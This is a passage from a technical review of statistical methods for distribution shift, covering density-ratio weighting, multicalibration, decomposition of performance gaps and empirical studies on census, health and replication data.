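If F can represent the true ratio, the maximum is at least as large as the original bound. But the two conditions restrict F only loosely. Setting F(x) = 1 everywhere satisfies both, whatever the shift, so the network may end up far from the true ratio.

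A further term in the objective makes the network's internal features similar for the two protected groups in the target. This term can be counterproductive under asymmetric shift if it is combined only with source training. It moves the shifted group's features to a region where all the labelled examples come from the other group, so the classifier applies the other group's patterns to both. The entropy term gives the classifier some training on the shifted group's unlabelled inputs.

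Havaldar and colleagues prove that, unlike in weighted training, the sampling error of their objective doesn't depend on the size or variance of the importance weights. The comparison assumes the weights are known and covers only the error in estimating each objective from a sample. Weighted training estimates the target loss itself, while their objective estimates an upper bound on it that may be loose.

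They tested the method on four standard fairness data sets, creating the shifts by sampling along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Over 50 runs, it generally balanced accuracy and equal error rates across groups better than the alternatives did. On one data set, KLIEP and LSIF, the direct ratio estimators described earlier, had as much as 20 to 40 times the variance in error. When only one group shifted, the method in the best cases halved the gap in error rates at similar accuracy, but on a data set about crime in American communities it did about as well as an ordinary network.

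### One outcome model for many targets

The doubly robust estimator uses a density ratio to correct an outcome model's errors for one target. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, make the correction in advance, for every target whose density ratio belongs to a chosen class. Let ĝ(x) be the outcome model's prediction, between 0 and 1. The model's error in the target's average outcome is again E_p[w(x)(y − ĝ(x))], where only w depends on the target. So the team trains ĝ until

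|E_p[c(x)(y − ĝ(x))]| ≤ α

for every function c in the class. If w is one of them, the error in the target's average outcome is at most α. Kim and colleagues call such a model multicalibrated, though other work calls this weaker version of the condition multiaccuracy.

The class contains every ratio that a chosen type of source-versus-target classifier can represent. For logistic regression, these are exponentials of linear functions of the inputs. If no member of the class matches w exactly, let Δ be the source average of |c(x) − w(x)| for any chosen member c. The theorem states that, for any target,

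error of ĝ ≤ error of weighting with the best-fitting ratio in the class + α + Δ.

A single model trained once on the source is therefore nearly as accurate as weighting each target separately. The proof needs covariate shift.

The training algorithm, MCBoost, starts from any prediction model and uses regression to search for a function c that correlates with the model's errors. If it finds one, it adjusts the predictions to remove the correlation, then searches again. In the earlier age-band example, the outcome model predicted 20% for old patients instead of 30%, which gave a target average of 0.16 instead of 0.22. If c is 3 for old patients and 0.5 for young ones, its correlation with the errors is 0.2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.06, which equals the shortfall in the target average.

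This suits a small hospital well, because it only has to average the predictions over its own charts. With 400 charts, the sampling error is at most 0.025, however many inputs there are. The difficulty moves to the source, where testing a function c on n records has a sampling error of up to about √(E_p[c²]/n). This error depends on the same second moment as the effective sample size. If 100 inputs each shift by 0.5, the second moment is 7 × 10¹⁰, and no realistic source would have enough records for the test.

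### Predicting mortality and voting

Kim and colleagues used one American health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another, from ten inputs such as age, smoking and income. The source survey had 20,050 people and a death rate of 27.7%, and the target survey had 19,738 people and a rate of 17.6%. The table shows the error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points.

| Population | Source average | Weights from one overall ratio | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
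|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 8.63 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Black | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.66 | −0.52 |

Multicalibration reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 subgroups. In 7 of the 12, its error was also lower than that of weights fitted separately to each subgroup, although those weights used the target's charts and the multicalibrated model didn't. Its error was still large for young adults, at 1.76 percentage points, or nearly 80% of their true death rate of 2.2%.

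Another experiment used 31,319 online interviews to predict voting in the 2014 midterm election, with artificially extreme shifts. When MCBoost used linear regression to search for errors, its estimates were close to correct under all three kinds of shift. When it used decision trees, the estimates were accurate for shifts generated by a tree but not for shifts generated by logistic regression. The team therefore doesn't have to estimate the density ratio, but it still has to guess what form the ratio might take.

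### Weights that are right for sets of patients

A related method uses multicalibration to produce importance weights. In *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights*, Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021) first show that no efficient algorithm can find accurate weights for individual inputs in general. Suppose the source is uniform over 200-bit strings, and the target is either the same distribution or the output of a secure pseudorandom generator that expands a random 100-bit seed. In the first case, every weight is 1. In the second, at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings can occur, so a typical target string has a weight of about 2¹⁰⁰ or more. No efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart from samples, by the definition of a secure generator.

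They therefore ask for weights v(x) that are reasonable for every set C in some collection, such as all patients with a given diagnosis. The requirement is

target share of C / source share of C ≤ average of v(x) over target patients in C ≤ average of w(x) over target patients in C.

The lower limit ensures large weights for a group that has become more common, and the upper limit prevents the weights from exaggerating the change.

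Matching each set's total share is not enough. Suppose two groups of patients each make up 10% of the source, but the first makes up 36% of the target and the second 4%, so their true weights are 3.6 and 0.4. Swapping these weights still gives the two groups together their correct share of 40%. But the average weight of target patients in these groups is then 0.72, although the groups together are twice as common in the target as in the source. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the maximum-entropy method, which has the same objective as entropy balancing, can violate either limit by any factor.

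Their solution divides the inputs into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same weight, equal to the cell's share of the target population divided by its share of the source population. The partition is multicalibrated if, within each cell and for every set in the collection, the fractions of source and target patients who belong to the set differ by at most α. The algorithm starts with a single cell and trains a classifier to find a set that distinguishes the cell's source patients from its target patients. If it finds one, it splits the cell along that set. When there are too many cells, it merges those with similar weights, and it sets aside cells with extreme weights. The number of cells doesn't depend on how many sets the collection contains.

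The resulting weights can miss the lower limit by at most 2α E_p[v²] and the upper limit by at most 3α E_p[v²], each divided by the target share of C. With α = 0.01, E_p[v²] = 2 and 10% of the target in C, these margins are 0.4 and 0.6. When ten inputs each shift by 0.5, the true E_p[v²] is 12 and the margins are 2.4 and 3.6, which would make the limits almost meaningless for a set this small.

### Accurate averages can hide a high loss

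A model can predict the average outcome of every target population correctly and still be badly wrong about individual patients. Suppose half of old patients have a genetic marker that gives them a 60% risk, and the other half have no risk. A model that predicts 30% for every old patient has zero average error in that age group. So does a model that gets the marker backwards, predicting 0% for patients with it and 60% for the rest. If the class contains only functions of age, both models pass every test for these patients. Their average squared errors are 0.21 and 0.48, compared with 0.12 for a model that predicts the correct risks.

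Including the marker in the class would expose the second model, but in general the guarantee concerns averages, where errors in opposite directions cancel, while a loss penalises errors in both directions. The team could instead apply the theorem to a finished model's loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and treated as the outcome y. This would estimate that model's loss in many targets, but training would need such an estimate for every candidate model.

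Weights from a multicalibrated partition have a similar limitation. They estimate the share of target patients in each set in the collection to within α. If a model's expected loss m(x) lies between 0 and 1, it equals the average, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of a function that is 1 where m(x) is above t and 0 elsewhere. The weighted loss is therefore within α of the target loss if the collection includes, for every t, the set of patients whose expected loss is above t. A team might manage to include these sets for one finished model, but for training the collection would have to contain them for every candidate model, and finding differences between source and target over such a rich collection takes more data.

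## How much of real population differences covariate shift explains

When a model trained on census or traffic records does much worse in a new place, covariate shift usually explains less than half of the drop. The rest arises because cases with the same recorded inputs have different outcomes there, and even weighting by a perfect density ratio can't correct for that. Weighting is better justified when recorded inputs determined who entered the data, as in many surveys and trials.

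### Splitting a performance gap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Covariate shift could explain the drop if Maryland has more people whose employment is hard to predict. The drop could also occur because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states, which is not covariate shift.

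Let m_p(x) and m_q(x) be the model's expected loss at inputs x in the source and the target. The gap between the two populations is

E_q[m_q(x)] − E_p[m_p(x)] = (E_q[m_p(x)] − E_p[m_p(x)]) + E_q[m_q(x) − m_p(x)].

The difference in brackets comes from changing the inputs alone, and the final average comes from changing y given x.

In the age-band example, suppose again that old patients receive worse care at the new hospital, so the model's loss on them is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The loss is 0.14 in the source and 0.34 in the target, a gap of 0.20. This formula attributes 0.08 of the gap to the inputs and 0.12 to y given x. We could equally change y given x first, keeping the source's age mix. That raises the loss only from 0.14 to 0.18, because the source has few old patients, and leaves 0.16 for the inputs. *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats the attribution as a cooperative game. The standard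 solution to such games, the Shapley value, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders.

Lack of overlap between the populations is a more serious problem. m_p(x) is the average loss on source patients with inputs x, so it is undefined for kinds of patients the source lacks. If only the new hospital treats children, we cannot tell how much of the loss on children comes from a change in y given x.

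Cai and colleagues therefore compare y given x only on a shared distribution s(x), proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high where both populations have many people. The gap becomes

(E_s[m_p] − E_p[m_p]) + E_s[m_q − m_p] + (E_q[m_q] − E_s[m_q]).

The middle term measures the change in y given x, and the outer two count as input shift. In the example, the shared distribution has 36% old patients. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method.

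| Way of splitting the gap of 0.20 | Due to inputs | Due to y given x |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Change y given x first | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Shared distribution | 0.128 | 0.072 |

Estimating the split requires outcomes from both populations and a classifier that distinguishes source from target inputs. The weights are easier to estimate than full density ratios because they are proportional to the relative ratio with a = 0.5 and so have an upper limit.

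If the middle term is large, collecting target labels or recording new inputs may help. If the model does badly on people who are rare in the source, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting data on them. Reweighting helps mainly when hard cases already present in the source are more common in the target.

### Census and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this method to five collections of American census records and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). The table shows how much accuracy a standard tree-based model lost in eight of their comparisons, and how much of that loss came from changes in y given x.

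| Prediction task | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to y given x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
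| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income (artificial shift) | Mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Across all the data, 169 pairs of populations had an accuracy drop of more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, changes in the distribution of y given x accounted for over half of the drop. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 80%. Either figure may overstate how often this happens across population pairs in general, since selecting pairs with large drops favours whichever kind of shift reduces accuracy most.

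Covariate shift alone can still reduce a model's performance substantially. In the last row, Liu and colleagues used only Californians and changed only the age mix, from 80% in the younger group to 20%, and the model lost 11.2 points. Among the natural shifts, changes in the inputs were the main cause of the loss only in comparisons between years.

Robust training was not a reliable remedy. The ranking of 22 methods changed from one shift to another, and the results of distributionally robust methods depended heavily on their settings.

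Liu and colleagues improved the transfer from California to Puerto Rico far more by adding one input, how well each person speaks English. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop from California's accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California barely changed, so a developer with only the California data would have had little reason to add this input.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 pairs of places, likewise attributes such shifts to missing variables. It suggests that covariate shift matters more for images, because people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from.

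### The replication studies

Psychology offers an unusually direct test because many laboratories have run the same experiments on different people. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 such studies from 65 sites in two large replication projects. They used the full data from one site, but only the participants' background characteristics from a second, to predict the second site's result. They then checked whether their prediction interval contained the actual result.

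The intervals' coverage was too low both with and without reweighting, so matching the participants' characteristics left substantial differences between sites. Jin and colleagues also cite work by Lu and colleagues, in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites, and a more favourable study by Kern and colleagues.

More surprisingly, they found that the covariate shift is still informative. It often puts an upper bound on the conditional shift, which nobody can observe without outcomes from the target population. The pattern appears only when each shift is standardised by the natural variation in the quantity that shifts.

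The scale on which shifts are measured matters. Suppose the recorded inputs explain 10% of the variance in an outcome with standard deviation 1. The part they explain has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.95. If each part shifts by a tenth of its own standard deviation, the inputs move the average outcome by 0.03 and the remainder moves it by 0.09. Reweighting removes only the 0.03. But the team can measure the standardised shift of 0.1 in the inputs and use it to judge how much wider the interval should be.

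Jin and colleagues present this as an empirical regularity, and it could fail elsewhere. In one of the two projects, the organisers invited laboratories where they expected the original findings to hold, so large systematic differences were unlikely. Two hospitals with nearly identical patients, for example, could have very different outcomes because their treatment protocols differ.

### Hybrid weighting

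Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, turn the pattern into a method. They divide the space of inputs and outcomes into J small cells of equal probability, and assume that the target differs from the source in two ways. A systematic shift changes a few inputs x_D, as when a hospital specialises in older patients. A random shift then makes each cell slightly more or less common, in no particular direction. The target's density in cell j, divided by the source's, is

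w(x_D) × Wⱼ/W̄,

where w is an ordinary density ratio over the inputs in x_D, the Wⱼ are independent positive random numbers, and W̄ is their average. Each cell covers outcomes as well as inputs, so the random shift also changes y given x.

If there is only a random shift, the difference between the source and target sample averages of any quantity f has a variance of about

(1/n_source + 1/n_target + δ²) × the variance of f, where δ² = Var(W)/J.

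The same δ² applies to every quantity, so the team can estimate it from the inputs and use it for the outcome.

Suppose δ² is 0.001 and there are 10,000 records from each population. Sampling contributes 0.0002 and the random shift contributes 0.001. A nominal 95% interval that allows only for sampling would contain the target's average 58% of the time. With a million records from each population, coverage falls to 7%, because the interval narrows while the shift stays the same size.

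Reweighting treats every difference in the inputs as systematic, so it spends precision on correcting accidents. For a purely random shift, Jin and Rothenhäusler instead average an outcome model's predictions over both samples. The best share for the source is

α = (1/n_target) / (1/n_source + δ² + 1/n_target).

With 10,000 source records, 400 target charts and the same δ², α is 0.69. The team should rely mostly on the source's mix of patients, because the noise in an average over 400 charts is larger than the real difference between the populations.

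The hybrid version also corrects the systematic shift. Its estimate of the target's average outcome is

(1/n_source) Σ ŵ(x_D)(y − m̂(x)) + (1/n_target) Σ m̂(x′),

where x′ are the target's charts. This looks like the doubly robust estimator, but the weights depend only on x_D. The prediction m̂ is a blend of two outcome models, one that uses all the inputs and one that uses only x_D. When the target sample is small, the blend leans towards the second model and largely ignores chance differences in the other inputs.

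The team can choose x_D from subject knowledge, or include in it the inputs whose averages differ between the populations by more than a random shift would produce. The theory assumes x_D is known in advance, so choosing it from the data is a heuristic.

Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the methods on three datasets. In one of the replication projects, purely random adjustment reduced the typical error for one hypothesis by up to 40% compared with doubly robust weighting. In a second dataset, with 13 groups of participants that researchers had chosen to be different, the hybrid method usually had the lowest error, although purely random adjustment came close.

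Predicting the share of people with high incomes across American states was harder. Both new methods had smaller errors than weighting, but their intervals were still too narrow for several states, including California and New York. Jin and Rothenhäusler raise one likely reason. Outcomes may shift more than inputs do, and a δ² estimated from inputs would then be too small.

### Reweighted and unweighted training

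The same reasoning applies to training a prediction model. In *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) start with a model trained on the source population and move it part of the way towards the target, using only averages for subgroups of the target population. They prove that under a purely random shift, training with entropy-balancing weights is equivalent in large samples to moving the whole way, a step of 1. If the best step is γ, any step shorter than 2γ lowers the expected loss, so training with these weights may increase the loss when γ is below one half.

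Estimating an average shows when that happens. As estimates of the target's true average, the source average has an error variance proportional to 1/n_source + δ², and the target sample's average has one proportional to 1/n_target. With the numbers above, these are 0.0011 and 0.0025. Moving all the way from the source average to the target sample's average more than doubles the variance, while moving 31% of the way reduces it to 0.0008. Full reweighting would beat no reweighting only with more than about 900 target records.

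On real data, including daily sales of 50 products at ten shops, the partial step generally beat the unweighted model. It also improved predictions more consistently than entropy balancing did.

### Job changers in Japan

Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, used weighting to produce earlier estimates of the share of people changing full-time jobs in Japan whose pay rises by more than 10%. The government publishes this statistic after a delay of 6 to 13 months. Japan's largest private employment agency has its own figures within a day, but it handles less than 5% of job changes and its clients are unrepresentative. In late 2018 they averaged about 31 years old, compared with 40 in the official survey, and 79% had degrees, compared with 35%.

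Takada and Izumi weighted the agency's records with uLSIF, the least-squares ratio estimator. They didn't believe that age, education, industry and the other recorded inputs accounted for all the differences, so they multiplied the predicted chance of a pay rise by a constant β estimated from earlier periods. The table shows the average error in percentage points over 11 half-years.

| Method | Three inputs in the weights | All inputs in the weights |
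|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, no weights | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Weights and β | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Weights, β and a random forest classifier | 1.74 | 1.60 |

We can't credit the whole improvement to the weights, because β is also less noisy than the constant used in the extrapolation. The extrapolation multiplies the agency's current figure by the ratio of the official figure to the agency's figure one year earlier, while β averages over more periods. An unweighted estimate with an equally well-estimated constant would have been a fairer comparison, but Takada and Izumi don't report one.

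### Cancer patients at six hospitals

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* examines models that predict recurrence after surgery for colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, and measures the average gap between predicted and observed risk. For models trained on Johns Hopkins patients treated with surgery alone, the gap was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Five-year survival without recurrence was 22% at Johns Hopkins, about 25% in Rotterdam and Yokohama, and 62% in Graz. Testing only in Rotterdam would have missed the large gap in Graz.

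The study then weighted the training patients to resemble those in a published meta-analysis. One set of weights used eight bands of predicted risk. Another multiplied those weights by a kernel estimate of the density ratio over all the inputs. Among surgery-only patients, weighting reduced the average gap for three of the five training hospitals. Among patients who also had chemotherapy, the risk-band weights reduced it for four of the five, by about 5% to over 50%. The ranking of patients by risk hardly changed.

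Adding the density ratio tended to worsen the results. The study attributes this to inconsistent reporting in the meta-analysis, but the hospitals also had only 70 to 1,058 patients per group, far too few for a kernel estimate with seven inputs.

The risk-band weights are better understood as covariate weights based on a one-number summary of the inputs, although the study calls them a correction for changes in y given x. Predicted risk is a function of the inputs, so weighting by it leaves y given x unchanged. The success of these weights supports using fewer dimensions.

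### When recorded inputs decide who is in the data

Suppose a person's chance of entering the source data depends only on the recorded inputs x. Then, among people with the same x, those who entered have the same distribution of outcomes as those who didn't:

p(y | x, included) = p(y | x).

A survey that deliberately samples more old people than young ones satisfies the covariate shift assumption by design, and its designers know the weights. Trial investigators who recruit by recorded criteria are in a similar position, although weighting can't represent the patients they excluded altogether. In both cases there are usually few relevant inputs, so the team avoids most of the work of modelling a high-dimensional distribution.

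Jin and Rothenhäusler likewise recommend weighting for stable, recorded differences such as investigators' sampling criteria. Intervals based on balancing weights had close to the intended coverage in their data from deliberately varied groups, but not in the replication project whose sites had not been chosen to differ.

The employment agency's records don't meet this condition. Its clients are people whom employers will pay a fee to hire, and employers judge them partly on qualities missing from the agency's data. Surveys can have the same problem when people decline to answer for reasons the survey doesn't record.

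### What a small labelled sample can test

A sample of 100 target labels can reveal a large conditional shift. In the age-band example, the weighted source data predict a loss of 0.22, but the true target loss is 0.34. If each loss is 0 or 1 and the weighted prediction has negligible error, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference about 80% of the time with 100 random target patients, and only a third of the time with 25. Detecting a difference of 0.02 about 80% of the time would take about 3,500 patients.

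A failed test doesn't show whether y given x has changed or the weights are wrong. The test can also pass when y given x has changed, because a higher loss in one group of patients can cancel a lower loss in another. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Experiences Large Model Decay and Why?*, therefore search for subgroups in which the model's performance has fallen sharply, then test which variables explain the fall. Each subgroup contains only part of the labelled sample, so detecting a problem in a smaller subgroup takes more labels overall.

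Target labels can also be added to the training data. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the Californian data, chosen either at random or from a region where the distribution of y given x differed most between the two places. For their tree-based model, the region included college-educated women over 30 working roughly full-time in fields such as management, law and education. They concluded that a small amount of target data "goes a long way". But they had 4,000 Puerto Rican records to help them find the region, and a hospital with only 250 labels would have much less guidance in choosing patients.
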